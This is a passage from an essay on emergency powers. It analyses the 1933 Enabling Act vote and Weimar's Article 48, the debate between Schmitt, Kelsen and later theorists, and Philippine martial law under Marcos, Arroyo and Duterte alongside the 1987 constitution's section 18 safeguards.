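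Hitler also wanted, and may have needed, votes from the Centre Party. He promised to use the act sparingly and agreed to keep a small committee informed. Brüning later recalled that the party had asked for a letter promising to restore the civil liberties suspended after the fire, and that Hitler and Frick assured its leader the letter was on its way. The letter never arrived. Schneider doubts Brüning's account of the timing but not that the two sides negotiated. The Centre and every other party present except the Social Democrats voted for the act. The chair, Hermann Göring, announced 441 votes to 94, which a recount corrected to 444 to 94.

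Göring calculated the required majority as if the Communist seats did not exist, and he got the second step wrong too. By the correct rule, 359 of the 538 deputies present had to vote yes, and about 444 did. The act would have passed even if all 109 missing deputies had come and voted no, since two-thirds of the full house was 432. The arrests would have mattered if the Centre had voted against the act. Without the Centre's 73 votes, it would have had about 371, enough in the depleted chamber but too few in a full one. By detaining deputies, Hitler had made the Centre's consent less necessary before he asked for it. The Centre could still have joined the Social Democrats in boycotting the vote, but it had just helped to pass the rule that made a boycott useless.

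The Reichsrat approved the Enabling Act unanimously the same evening. By then the Nazis controlled every state government, in several cases through commissioners installed under the Fire Decree, and Papen's delegates cast Prussia's votes. Much of the pressure to pass the act therefore came from measures taken under Article 48, although the article wasn't the act's legal basis.

The act contained safeguards, some of them copied from 1923. None held for long:

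- It was to lapse if another government replaced "the present" one. The conservative leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, but lawyers generally took the view that the government was the same as long as Hitler led it.
- It protected the Reichstag as an institution. In July the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis.
- It protected the Reichsrat. The government took over the states that the chamber represented, and then abolished it in February 1934 with its own consent.
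- It was to expire after four years. The one-party Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree.

The sunset failed because the act let the cabinet remove everyone who might have refused to renew it.

### The clause, the parliament or the people around Hindenburg

Many historians have blamed Article 48 itself. According to Endo's *Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution*, earlier studies often treat its abuse late in Hindenburg's presidency as a key cause of the collapse. Endo objects that these studies reason mainly from the outcome, and compares the views of Hugo Preuß, who drafted the article, with those of Carl Schmitt. Schmitt argued in 1924 that the president could override constitutional rules to save the constitution's "political substance", according to *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010). The Holocaust Memorial Museum calls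 the article a fatal flaw but not the only cause.

Ebert's presidency is the best test of this view. He had the same vague trigger, the same power of dissolution and no implementing law, and his decrees had no reliable end dates. He faced attempted coups, uprisings and hyperinflation, yet the republic survived and he gave the powers back. The defective clause was therefore not enough to destroy the republic on its own. But Ebert also had advantages that Hindenburg's chancellors lacked or did not want, above all a broad group of parties willing to pass difficult laws together. His decrees also left forms and precedents that later governments could use for other ends. His case does not show which of the other causes mattered more.

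The Reichstag could probably still have governed in July 1930. Brüning's decree would have survived by 229 votes to 228 if eight deputies had changed sides, yet he made no serious attempt to negotiate, so the deadlock at that point was partly the government's own choice. It became real from July 1932, when the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats and could block any government but would never form one together. The Depression and Hindenburg's decision to call elections in the middle of it both did much to bring this about.

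Hans Mommsen, whose work Raithel and Strenge discuss, argues that Hitler used tools that the republic's conservative "gravediggers" had prepared for him. The takeover of Prussia is strong evidence for his view, because the deadlock in the Reichstag did not require Papen to dismiss Prussia's ministers. Conservatives around the president also chose to make Hitler chancellor, which Article 48 did not oblige them to do. I think their aims best explain why emergency government turned against the republic after 1930, while the clause explains why this took so little effort and met so little organized resistance.

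A better clause might still have changed what happened. France's 1958 constitution forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while using emergency powers. Under such a rule, the vote of 18 July 1930 would have stood, and Brüning would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats or resign. The September election, in which the Nazis made their breakthrough, would not have taken place. The same rule would have helped less by 1932, because a Reichstag dominated by extremists could have cancelled decrees but not replaced them.

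Stibbe draws a different lesson, that emergency powers are safer when parliament lends them for a limited time than when it can only object afterwards. The acts of 1923 support him, and he sees West Germany's emergency laws of 1968 as their successors. But the Enabling Act of 1933 also had an expiry date and parliament's prior consent, by a two-thirds majority. In 1923, unlike in 1933, the deputies could refuse without fear of arrest, and they were still in office when the powers ran out.

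## Carl Schmitt's theory of the exception and its rivals

Article 48 called for a law to settle its details. The jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), who taught constitutional law in Bonn and Berlin during the Weimar years, developed a theory that implies any such law will fail in the worst kind of crisis, because nobody can write rules for an event that nobody has foreseen. Many later writers on emergency powers define their positions by agreeing or disagreeing with him. Readers are rightly wary of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. His record does not refute the theory, but he mixed claims about how emergencies work with claims about who ought to hold power in them, and the two need separate treatment.

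### Schmitt's argument from 1921 to 1932

*Dictatorship* (1921) traces the history of the distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship. Schmitt's examples of the commissarial type are the Roman dictator and the agent whom an absolute king sent out with extraordinary powers. The agent acted for the king and could not decide for himself that an exception existed. The governments of the French Revolution claimed much more power, setting aside the whole legal order in the name of the people while ruling them by force. A sovereign dictator of this kind does not need authorization from the old constitution, because he is replacing it, and the new one does not yet exist to provide any. Schmitt placed the German president in the commissarial class, since under Article 48 he could suspend the constitution but not abolish it.

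*Political Theology* (1922) opens with Schmitt's best-known sentence: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation. In chaos, nobody can predict what applying them will do.
2. Nobody can describe future emergencies in advance, or list the measures that will end them.
3. A constitution can therefore do no more than name the person who may act.
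4. Someone must judge whether the situation is normal, and no rule fully determines that judgment.
5. Whoever makes this judgment free of anyone else's control is the sovereign.

Schmitt knew that constitutions try to contain emergencies with time limits, lists of powers and mutual controls. He thought these made the question of sovereignty less pressing but did not remove it. An exception in his sense involves authority that is unlimited in principle and the suspension of the entire existing order, and he said that not every emergency decree qualifies. By that standard, Brüning's finance decrees of 1930 were not an exception, so a lawyer who cites Schmitt to defend such measures is using an argument about a much rarer event.

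One sentence of Article 48 let the president take the measures necessary to restore order, and the next listed seven rights he could suspend. Most lawyers inferred that he had to respect everything not on the list. As the legal philosopher Vinx explains in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Schmitt disagreed in 1924 because he distinguished suspending a rule from infringing it. A suspended right has no legal force, so any official may ignore it. When the president infringes a right, it stays in force and he makes an exception to it in a particular case. Freedom of worship, for example, was not among the seven rights, so most lawyers thought the president could not restrict it. Schmitt thought the president could not suspend it but could personally order the police to stop a particular service. He cited a member of the constituent assembly who had said that Article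 48 would permit even the use of poison gas against unrest.

By 1931 Schmitt was asking who should protect the constitution as a whole. *The Guardian of the Constitution* rejects parliament, which he thought had become a place where parties fought for sectional interests, and it also rejects a constitutional court. He argued that if a statute plainly contradicts the text, any judge can decline to apply it, so a special court is unnecessary. If people reasonably disagree about whether it does, the court has no clear rule to apply and will be making constitutional law itself. *The Schmitelsen Court*, by Bassok, draws out a more practical objection. Judges owe their independence to being bound by statute, and Schmitt doubted that legal expertise alone would let them stand up to an elected parliament. He thought the president could do so because the whole people had elected him, which also made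 him independent of the parties, though not of politics.

*Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) deals with parties that wanted to destroy the Weimar Republic. Leading lawyers held that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the constitution under Article 76. On that view, a hostile party could win power lawfully and then shut its rivals out. Schmitt replied that a constitution does not provide a legal way to abolish itself, so its basic principles cannot be amended. Sympathetic readers think he wanted to save the republic by denying such parties an equal chance at power. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his defence of the constitution as at times barely distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one.

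Events confirmed half of Schmitt's analysis. Hitler did use Article 76 to pass the Enabling Act, but Hindenburg, whom Schmitt had chosen as guardian of the constitution, had already appointed Hitler chancellor and signed the Reichstag Fire Decree.

### Where the inference fails

Schmitt's descriptive claim is that rules no longer settle what to do in an extreme crisis, that somebody then decides, and that this shows who really holds power. He also makes the normative claim that this person should decide alone, without court review.

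Schmitt's descriptive claim is partly right, since no list of emergency triggers is complete. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many Western democracies seem to contain nobody who could successfully suspend the whole of the law, and they obviously have legal orders. So Schmitt's thesis must be about what makes a legal order legitimate, not what it needs in order to exist, and the unpredictability of emergencies can't settle the question of legitimacy.

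If no rule foresees every crisis, somebody must use judgment, but one person need not judge whether there is a crisis, what to do about it, and when it is over. A rule can specify who makes a decision without specifying what they decide, and a constitution can give these three judgments to three different bodies. The older Roman practice already separated the consul's decision to appoint a dictator from the dictator's choice of means.

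Schmitt took his reason for refusing to divide the decision from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist. Bodin thought that if a prince had to consult the people before setting a law aside, sovereignty would pass back and forth between them. He considered this absurd, though many working constitutions operate in roughly this way.

A better defense of Schmitt is that if parliament declares the emergency over and the president disagrees, whichever prevails was the sovereign all along. But this makes the thesis empty, because it identifies the sovereign only after the conflict has been decided. It also doesn't explain why one side wins. Schmitt's sovereign can suspend the law only with the support of a large and powerful enough part of society. A parliamentary vote to end the emergency gives soldiers and officials a focal point for refusing the president's orders, so the legal division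 of authority can affect who prevails.

Vinx finds two further inconsistencies. Schmitt objected to a constitutional court because settling disputed questions amounts to making the constitution, but a president who alone determines what threatens the constitution does the same. Schmitt also held that not even a parliamentary supermajority may abolish the classical liberal rights, yet that the president may override them whenever he identifies an enemy.

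### Kelsen's reply

Hans Kelsen, Schmitt's main opponent, had helped to draft the Austrian constitution of 1920 and sat on the constitutional court it created. Vinx summarizes Kelsen's case for such courts in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, the English edition of the debate. The case rests on a hierarchy of rules. A judge uses some discretion in applying a statute, and a legislature likewise applies the constitution when it passes a statute, though with much more discretion. Because the difference is one of degree, anyone who accepts that a higher authority should review officials and lower courts has no good reason to exempt legislatures and governments.

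Kelsen answered Schmitt in a 1931 essay, *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He argued that a constitution exists to limit power, so the body that holds the power is its worst possible guardian, because nobody should judge his own cause. *Who watches the watchmen?* (Alves da Silva, 2024) reconstructs the rest of his argument. Schmitt had adapted the idea of the head of state as a "neutral" power from Benjamin Constant, who had written about constitutional monarchs. Kelsen thought the doctrine had served to keep monarchs free from effective control, and he was astonished to see it applied to a republic. He also noted that Schmitt saw parliament as the danger to the constitution. But the president and his ministers were by then governing through Article 48, and Kelsen thought the constitution's survival depended on whether their actions were legal. He answered the objection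 that a constitutional court would be political by saying that every judgment involves some exercise of power.

Kelsen made much the better argument about who should guard the constitution, but he was less helpful about what a court can do during an emergency. Bassok notes that Kelsen did not want judges to strike down laws in the name of vague ideals such as justice, since this would give too much political power to people nobody had chosen to exercise it. "Public security and order" is hardly more precise than "justice". A court of the kind Kelsen wanted could check whether the right people had signed a decree and whether it suspended only the listed rights, but ruling that order was not really in danger would have been much harder.

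Such a court also depends on other institutions, both for its membership and for carrying out its rulings. Kelsen lost his seat after a constitutional reform in 1929. He later criticized the judgment in the Prussian case, in which Schmitt acted for the Reich, and attributed that court's timidity to its reliance on the president to carry out its rulings.

Kelsen later wrote that misuse of Article 48 had destroyed German democracy and prepared the way for the Nazis. Alves da Silva contrasts him with George Schwab, Schmitt's translator, who credits the article with prolonging the republic's life by letting governments deal with crises. Ebert's presidency supports Schwab's view, but the later takeover of Prussia and the Reichstag Fire Decree support Kelsen's.

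### Keeping emergency powers under law

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted that a democracy in mortal danger may need something like a dictator. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he studied Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and set out eleven conditions for using such power safely. The most important are these:

- The survival of the state and its constitutional order must require it.
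- The people who will hold the powers may decide neither when the emergency begins nor when it ends.
- Whoever starts the emergency must provide specifically for its end.
- The measures must go no further than the crisis demands and must have no permanent effect.
- Those who use the powers must answer for what they did.

Rossiter's best evidence is Britain and the United States, which both gave their executives enormous powers in two world wars and remained democracies. But someone has to enforce his conditions. Hitler's cabinet met none of those listed here, and no one could force it to. Rossiter made an exception for Abraham Lincoln's taking emergency powers on his own initiative because he believed Lincoln had no alternative, but every ruler who seizes such powers will claim the same.

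The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that even in an emergency, officials must be able to justify their acts under law, including basic principles of fairness and equality, and that legislatures and governments share this duty with the courts. He calls an area where the law places no limits on officials a legal black hole, and one where there are some limits, such as a hearing, but they are too weak to restrain anyone, a grey hole. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. The Fire Decree supports his view, since its familiar form made it look lawful.

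The main objection to Dyzenhaus is that judges rarely behave as he hopes during an emergency. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), Britain's highest court declined to examine whether the home secretary had reasonable grounds for detaining a man without trial. Dyzenhaus admires Lord Atkin's dissent, which later became famous, but Liversidge lost. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule goes further, arguing that black and grey holes are unavoidable in any modern system of administrative law. Dyzenhaus can answer that a tribunal with access to secret evidence might do better than an ordinary court. Such a tribunal would help more with individual detentions, where judges can examine a file, than with the decision to declare an emergency.

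### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross shares this worry about disguise but draws the opposite conclusion. If judges will bend the law to accommodate a frightened government, it may be better to keep the emergency out of the law altogether. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposes that officials who believe a catastrophe leaves them no choice may break the law, provided they publicly admit doing so. The people or their representatives then decide whether to ratify the act, through indemnity or a pardon, or to let prosecutions and lawsuits proceed. Officials who cannot be sure of forgiveness have reason to break the law only when the need is great. And because the act remains illegal even if forgiven, it does not become a legal power for their successors.

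Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is the usual example. Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April, while Congress was not sitting, and Lincoln summoned it for 4 July. Before then he ordered a blockade of southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, spent money that Congress had not appropriated, and authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus along the railway route between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, as Story had thought, but Lincoln did not comply. He told Congress in July that he had taken his measures, "whether strictly legal or not", out of public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military orders in August but did not authorize suspension of the writ until 1863.

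The example fits Gross's model imperfectly. Lincoln came close to admitting that he had enlarged the army and navy illegally, but he defended the suspension of habeas corpus as constitutional, so he was not asking Congress to forgive it. Congress also had little freedom to refuse, because by July the troops were in the field and disowning the orders that had put them there might have lost the war. Ratification is a weak check when the official's actions have already made refusal dangerous. The model also assumes that officials will confess, although they will usually risk less by keeping their actions secret or relying on a strained legal opinion.

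### Doubts about legal limits altogether

Eric Posner and Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), think law was never the main restraint on the executive. They argue that in a crisis legal control comes too late to matter, and that limits fixed in advance may stop the executive from responding effectively. But American presidents, they argue, still face political constraints, above all the need to keep public support. In their view, the public can reject constitutional changes that leaders attempt, though it does not initiate them. This is a serious argument because it explains why a president might hesitate even when no court will stop him.

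Vinx replies that majority support offers little protection to an unpopular minority. Dissidents who know that the executive can treat them as enemies without legal control can't take part in politics freely, which weakens the political check too. The German election of March 1933, held under the Fire Decree, is a clear example. Vinx adds that Posner and Vermeule go further than Schmitt in one respect. Schmitt wanted to confine dictatorship to declared emergencies, while Posner and Vermeule hold that the modern administrative state has already made emergency government normal.

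The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben agrees that this has happened, but regards it as a disaster. *State of Exception* (2003) describes how governments came to use emergency methods as an ordinary way of governing, leaving people without legal protection from the state. His examples include the Fire Decree and the indefinite detention of terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. Rossiter, who was far more hopeful, had already conceded that some temporary crisis institutions were becoming permanent. But Agamben's thesis is too sweeping to explain why some leaders, such as Ebert, give the powers back.

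### What each view means for drafting

Schmitt's theory implies a bare clause that names who may act and little else. Posner and Vermeule would expect the wording to matter little, and their fear of disabling the executive is also a reason to avoid detail. Gross's model requires no clause for the catastrophic case, only a legislature able to forgive or punish officials afterwards. Rossiter's and Dyzenhaus's theories both require a detailed clause. Rossiter's must separate those who declare and end an emergency from those who use the powers, and Dyzenhaus's must guarantee that the executive gives reasons and that its decisions are reviewed. Agamben offers drafters no remedy, though his account gives them reason not to assume that any clause will be used only rarely.

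Leaving out an emergency clause is risky because governments without one still declare emergencies, and Gross's safeguard fails if the legislature has no real choice. A clause with little detail can be used quickly, but Article 48 of the Weimar constitution shows how easily a president can combine vague emergency powers with his other powers.

Schmitt's point about unforeseeable events is a good reason not to rely on long lists of dangers and permitted measures, but it is a much weaker argument against detailed procedures. A rule that powers lapse after thirty days unless parliament votes to extend them works equally well for an invasion, an epidemic or something nobody has imagined. The rule fails if parliament cannot meet, but drafters can foresee that too. West Germany's emergency laws of 1968 let a small committee of legislators act in parliament's place if an attack kept it from assembling.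 The trigger can therefore stay fairly open as long as the procedure is strict. The clause must also forbid the government to use emergency powers to detain or dismiss the people whose votes it needs. Otherwise the government could meet every deadline and still win the vote by removing its opponents.

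## The Philippines: Marcos's martial law and the 1987 safeguards

Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines from December 1965, could not lawfully stay in office past the end of 1973. In September 1972 he declared martial law, arrested the leaders of the opposition and closed most of the press. Four months later he proclaimed a new constitution that let him stay indefinitely, and he ruled until a popular revolt removed him in February 1986. The drafters of the 1987 constitution tried to prevent a repeat by writing a tighter emergency clause than the one Marcos had used. Two presidents have since declared martial law under the new clause.

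### The clause Marcos inherited

The Philippines' *1935 Constitution* (Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1935) allowed the president to suspend the writ of habeas corpus or place all or part of the country under martial law in case of invasion, insurrection or rebellion, "or imminent danger thereof", when public safety required it. He did not need anyone's approval or have to report to Congress. The emergency had no time limit, and Congress had no stated power to end it. Quezon writes in *Does Philippine Constitution Allow Presidents to Assume Absolute Power?* that people generally understood the clause as a list of options, starting with local measures and reaching national ones only as a last resort. But the wording did not require a president to follow that order.

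The bill of rights contradicted the clause on one point, because it allowed suspension of the writ only in an actual invasion, insurrection or rebellion. (The 1973 constitution resolved the conflict in the president's favour by adding "imminent danger" to the bill of rights as well.)

Marcos also had a safer procedure available. In a national emergency, Congress could pass a law authorizing the president to issue rules for a limited period, under whatever restrictions it chose. Germany's enabling acts of 1923 worked much the same way. Unlike martial law, this procedure required a vote in Congress.

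The limit of eight consecutive years as president was much better protected. To change it, three-quarters of each house had to propose an amendment or call a convention, and voters then had to approve the result at an election. A convention had been sitting since June 1971, and many people suspected that Marcos would try to use it to prolong his rule.

### Preparing an emergency

*How Marcos Kept his Martial Law Plans a Secret* (Ariate and Reyes, 2021) describes nearly three years of preparation for martial law. Juan Ponce Enrile, who became defence secretary in 1972, later said that he received a discreet request in December 1969 to study what the commander-in-chief clause allowed. He delivered the study in late January 1970, and a week later Marcos told him to draft the documents. Marcos gave other aides separate parts of the work: one had to imagine a government without Congress, and another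 studied the years when American governors had ruled by decree. In January 1971 President Nixon told his ambassador, Henry Byroade, that he would back Marcos "to the hilt" as long as Marcos was preserving the system.

Marcos had a real rebellion to cite when he proclaimed martial law in 1972. The communist New People's Army was fighting in the countryside, and there was heavy violence between Christians and Muslims in the south. According to the summary in Digest.ph's *Proclaiming a State of Martial Law in the Philippines* (1972), he cited more than 1,000 civilian deaths and 500,000 displaced people in Mindanao and Sulu. He also cited a Supreme Court ruling from December 1971. He had suspended habeas corpus after a grenade attack on an opposition rally that August, and the court had examined the facts and agreed that a rebellion existed. Its ruling on a limited measure gave him an argument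 for a much larger one. Ariate and Reyes think the communists were nowhere near able to seize power, but the martial law clause did not require a rebellion to be capable of succeeding.

A series of bombings hit Manila in 1972, and the government blamed communists. The CIA thought pro-Soviet groups had set at least some of the bombs, but could not definitely trace any to the Maoists who led the New People's Army. Ariate and Reyes conclude from later admissions and other evidence that Marcos's military was responsible for most of the bombings.

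On 14 September Marcos told Byroade that he would not declare martial law under present circumstances. He would act promptly if terrorists burned part of Manila or killed or kidnapped a top official or an ambassador, but he doubted that the communists could do such things yet. Eight days later gunmen fired on Enrile's convoy. Enrile has given incompatible accounts of the attack. In a yearbook interview in the mid-1980s he said that the attack was not his idea and that Marcos had used it to dramatize a decision he had already made. After turning against Marcos in 1986, he told reporters that it was faked. In his 2012 memoir, quoted in the Inquirer's *September 1972*, he called that accusation "ridiculous and preposterous". Whoever fired the shots, the attack cannot have prompted the decision, because Enrile said in the yearbook interview that he had delivered the martial law orders before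 the shooting.

### Two days between the date and the announcement

The declaration, Proclamation 1081, is dated 21 September, but Byroade already had a copy on the evening of the 20th. The Inquirer's *Marcos* (2021) reports that Marcos later told historians he had signed it on the 17th and postdated it. He can't have signed the final version that day, because it mentions a bombing on the 18th. In a footnote that the Inquirer's *History* quotes, he said instead that he signed it on the 21st and cleared it for use at 9 p.m. on the 22nd, fifty minutes after the ambush. He announced martial law on television at 7:15 p.m. on the 23rd, according to GMA News' *Proclamation 1081 placing the Philippines under Martial Law* (2016).

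The delay before the announcement mattered more than when Marcos actually signed the proclamation. Soldiers began making arrests around midnight on the 22nd, and by dawn they had detained many of the 400 people on their priority list, including journalists and delegates to the constitutional convention. UP Diliman's *Proclamation 1081* (2024) lists the opposition leaders Benigno Aquino and Jose Diokno among those arrested, and the ABS-CBN network among the broadcasters the military took over. By the time Marcos spoke, the people best placed to tell the public that he had overstepped his authority were in custody or had lost their means of publishing.

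Enrile recalled that Marcos had wanted to wait until Congress adjourned on 22 September, to avoid resistance from its members. Congress did not adjourn, but Marcos still imposed martial law. A few days later, legislators from both parties met in Aquino's cell and discussed holding a special session. Under the 1935 constitution, only the president could call one, and the next regular session was not due until 22 January 1973.

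Marcos used general orders to assert control over the rest of the government. In *General Order No. 1* (Lawphil, 1972), he declared that he would "govern the nation" as commander-in-chief. *General Order No. 3* (Lawphil, 1972) let the courts stay open but forbade them to hear cases about the validity of Proclamation 1081 or of anything he did under it. Another order, available in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' online library, sent pending subversion and rebellion cases to military tribunals.

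Even so, Marcos wanted legal cover. In *Marcos Diary Entry, 24 September 1972* (2012), he describes a meeting with four Supreme Court justices who wanted the court to review the proclamation. He threatened to declare a revolutionary government so that he could formally disregard them, and they urged him to keep "a color of constitutionality" in everything he did. Historians think he wrote the diary for eventual publication, and the editors suspect he was bluffing. But even as a bluff, a threat to abandon the constitution can persuade judges to approve almost anything that leaves its form in place.

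### Ratification by show of hands

Martial law gave Marcos power but did not extend his term. He needed the constitutional convention to do that, and it approved a draft on 30 November 1972, while some of its members were in detention. The draft's transitional articles would give him the powers of both president and prime minister until he convened an interim assembly, and they set no deadline for doing so. They would also make all his decrees part of the law of the land.

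Marcos called a plebiscite on a new constitution for 15 January 1973 and briefly allowed free debate, then ended the debate and postponed the vote. Instead, citizens' assemblies met in villages and city wards from 10 to 15 January. Anyone aged 15 or over could take part, and people generally voted by raising their hands in front of their neighbours. The 1935 constitution had limited the vote to literate citizens aged 21 or over and put an independent commission in charge of elections. On 17 January Marcos proclaimed the new constitution ratified, by 14,976,561 votes to 743,869. Five days later legislators arrived for the regular session and found that the authorities had closed the Senate's hall.

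Marcos used the emergency to make the constitution easier to amend. Nobody could campaign against his draft in the newspapers, and he could choose the voting method after seeing how the debate was going. Hitler had done something similar when he arrested deputies before the vote on the Enabling Act. Strict amendment rules therefore protect a constitution only if they also bind the government during an emergency.

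### How the Supreme Court let the new constitution stand

Josue Javellana and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to declare that the 1935 constitution was still in force. The court ruled on 31 March 1973, and its ten justices divided differently on each question:

- Six held that the ratification had not validly followed the 1935 amendment rule.
- Four held that the new constitution was in force because the people had accepted it. Two held that it was not, and four said they could not tell.
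- Six voted to dismiss the petitions.

Summaries such as Jur.ph's *Javellana vs. Executive Secretary* attribute the dismissal to substantial compliance and public acquiescence, but only four justices reasoned this way. The other two votes for dismissal came from justices who found the ratification invalid but thought that judges had no way to measure public acceptance and should leave the question to politics. The judgment concluded that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating the new constitution as in force. Most of the court thus found that Marcos had broken the ratification rule, but there was no majority for acting on that finding.

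According to Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. L-36142)*, the government argued that undoing the new constitution would cause chaos because the executive, many legislators and foreign governments had already adjusted to it. The US Congress had faced a similar difficulty over Lincoln's orders in 1861. Chief Justice Roberto Concepcion wanted the court to hear evidence, because the record raised grave doubts about the procedure and the reported count.

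Acceptance by the people has some merit as a test, since revolutions do produce valid constitutions and courts must eventually recognize which one the country is living under. But the court applied the test ten weeks after the event, while the government was jailing critics and controlling the news, so silence was very weak evidence of consent. Three of the four justices at the September meeting held that the constitution was in force. The fourth, Claudio Teehankee, voted against dismissal.

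When Marcos lifted martial law on 17 January 1981, the constitution already gave him most of the powers for which he had once needed it. In Lawphil's *Proclamation No. 2045*, he declared that "anarchy has been successfully checked", but he kept habeas corpus suspended for people already detained for rebellion or subversion, and for anyone his forces later arrested for those crimes. All his decrees stayed in force unless he changed them himself or the regular National Assembly expressly repealed them. A 1976 constitutional amendment also let him keep issuing new ones whenever he judged that there was a grave emergency or that the assembly had failed to act adequately.

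### What section 18 changed

Concepcion later served on the commission that drafted the 1987 constitution. The new martial law clause, Article VII, section 18, appears in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Executive Department* (1986). Almost every sentence of it answers something that Marcos had done:

| What Marcos did or could do | What section 18 provides |
| --- | --- |
| Could act on "imminent danger" alone | Requires an invasion or rebellion, and a need of public safety |
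| Kept martial law for more than eight years | Sets a limit of 60 days unless Congress extends it |
| Acted in secret and reported to nobody | Requires a report to Congress within 48 hours |
| Planned to wait for Congress to adjourn, since only he could recall it | Requires Congress to convene within 24 hours, without a call |
| Faced no stated power of revocation | Lets a majority of all members revoke martial law, and the president cannot set this aside |
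| Barred courts from reviewing Proclamation 1081 | Lets any citizen sue, and gives the Supreme Court 30 days to rule on the factual basis |
| Claimed the whole government as commander-in-chief | Keeps the constitution and the legislatures in operation |
| Sent civilians to military tribunals | Gives military courts no jurisdiction over civilians where civil courts can function |
| Held detainees until he ordered their release | During a suspension of the writ, requires a charge within three days or release |

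The narrower trigger would probably not have stopped Marcos, since the Supreme Court had already found a rebellion. The 60-day limit might have stopped him. Counted from 21 September 1972, it would have expired on 20 November, ten days before the convention approved the new constitution. To extend martial law, he would have needed a majority in a Congress he had been trying to avoid.

However, section 18 does not forbid the president to arrest the members of Congress who will vote on the extension. They are immune from arrest while Congress is in session, but only for offences that carry no more than six years in prison, and rebellion carries more. Detainees must be charged or released within three days, which makes mass arrests harder to sustain, but Congress can vote within that time.

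### Maguindanao in 2009

On 23 November 2009 gunmen in Maguindanao, a province in the southern region of Mindanao, murdered 58 people, 32 of them media workers. Suspicion fell on the Ampatuan clan, which controlled the province and had been allied with President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo. On 4 December she declared martial law in most of Maguindanao. She argued that the clan's armed followers were in rebellion because they had prevented the courts and police from functioning.

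The political review moved quickly. Arroyo sent her report on 6 December, Congress met in joint session on the 9th, and she lifted martial law on the 12th, before the legislators had voted. But the Supreme Court, which should have ruled by about mid-January 2010, took until March 2012 and then dismissed the petitions as moot in *Fortun v. Macapagal-Arroyo*. It reasoned that the president and Congress share the power over martial law, so judges should normally let Congress act first and step in only if it fails to. Justice Antonio Carpio dissented and would have struck down the proclamation because there had been no actual rebellion. By then a trial court had dismissed rebellion charges against members of the clan.

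Martial law lasted eight days, and Arroyo may have ended it to avoid a hostile debate, which would count as a success for the safeguards. But under *Fortun* a president could declare martial law without a rebellion, use the powers for a week and withdraw the declaration before anyone ruled on it, which left almost no chance of a legal penalty for a short emergency.

### Mindanao from 2017 to 2019

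On 23 May 2017 fighters from two groups aligned with Islamic State seized parts of Marawi, a city in Mindanao. President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law the same day over all of Mindanao, where more than 20 million people lived. Representative Edcel Lagman and others sued, and this time the court met its deadline, ruling on 4 July. In *Lagman v. Medialdea* it abandoned its view in *Fortun* that judges should wait for Congress.

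The court applied a lenient test. The president needed only probable cause to believe a rebellion existed, based on what he knew at the time, and mistakes in his report did not matter if the remaining facts were sufficient. He could also decide how much territory to cover, although the fighting was concentrated in one city. Eleven of the 15 justices upheld the proclamation in full, three would have confined it to part of Mindanao, and one would have struck it down. Some leniency is reasonable, because judges with 30 days and little access to military intelligence can't reconstruct a battle. But under section 18 they review only the factual basis for the declaration, so a real attack on one city was enough to justify martial law across a whole region.

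The army retook Marawi in October 2017. Congress extended martial law three times:

| Vote in Congress | For | Against | Extended to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | 261 | 18 | 31 December 2017 |
| December 2017 | 240 | 27 | 31 December 2018 |
| December 2018 | 235 | 28 | 31 December 2019 |

Martial law therefore lasted 31 months despite its 60-day limit. Congress may extend it "for a period to be determined by the Congress" if the rebellion persists and public safety requires it, and section 18 doesn't limit the length or number of extensions. The later requests relied partly on the communist insurgency, which had begun in 1969. If a rebellion that old counts, the condition that it "persist" may always be met. Lagman challenged the second and third extensions too, but the court upheld them by 10 votes to 5 in 2018 and 9 to 4 in 2019.

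### Why the House can outvote the Senate

Under section 18, Congress votes jointly on extending or revoking martial law, with senators and representatives counted together. On some other questions in the same article, such as whether a president is too ill to govern, the two houses vote separately. The Senate has 24 members, and the House originally had a maximum of 250. A majority of all 274 members is 138, so 138 representatives can extend martial law even if every senator votes no. To revoke it, all 24 senators would need at least 114 representatives to join them. The president usually has more influence in the House, because its members depend on him for money for their districts, while senators are elected nationally.

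Joint voting makes sense for revocation, because if each house had to approve it separately, a president could keep martial law in force by controlling just one. But under section 18, Congress extends martial law "in the same manner", so the houses vote jointly on extensions too. The drafters could have made extensions harder by requiring a separate majority in each house, while keeping the joint vote for revocation.

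The rule probably did not decide the votes on Mindanao, because most of the senators who took part also favoured each extension. The closest vote was on the last extension, which only 12 senators supported. That was half of the Senate's seats, so requiring a majority of all members in each house might have blocked the final year. Senator Leila de Lima, one of Duterte's main critics, could not vote on any of the extensions because she had been in jail since February 2017 on drug charges. Courts later acquitted her.

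Even so, Duterte's martial law was very different from Marcos's. Congress and the civil courts kept working, and the elections of May 2019 went ahead. Martial law ended on 31 December 2019 because Duterte did not ask for another extension, and he left office in 2022 at the end of his single six-year term. The constitution's text helped, but it is hard to say how much, because there is little sign that Duterte meant to use martial law to stay in power, though he talked at times of declaring a revolutionary government. Under Section 18, a president who wants more time must ask Congress, but a friendly Congress can still agree.

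### Abuses that need no declaration

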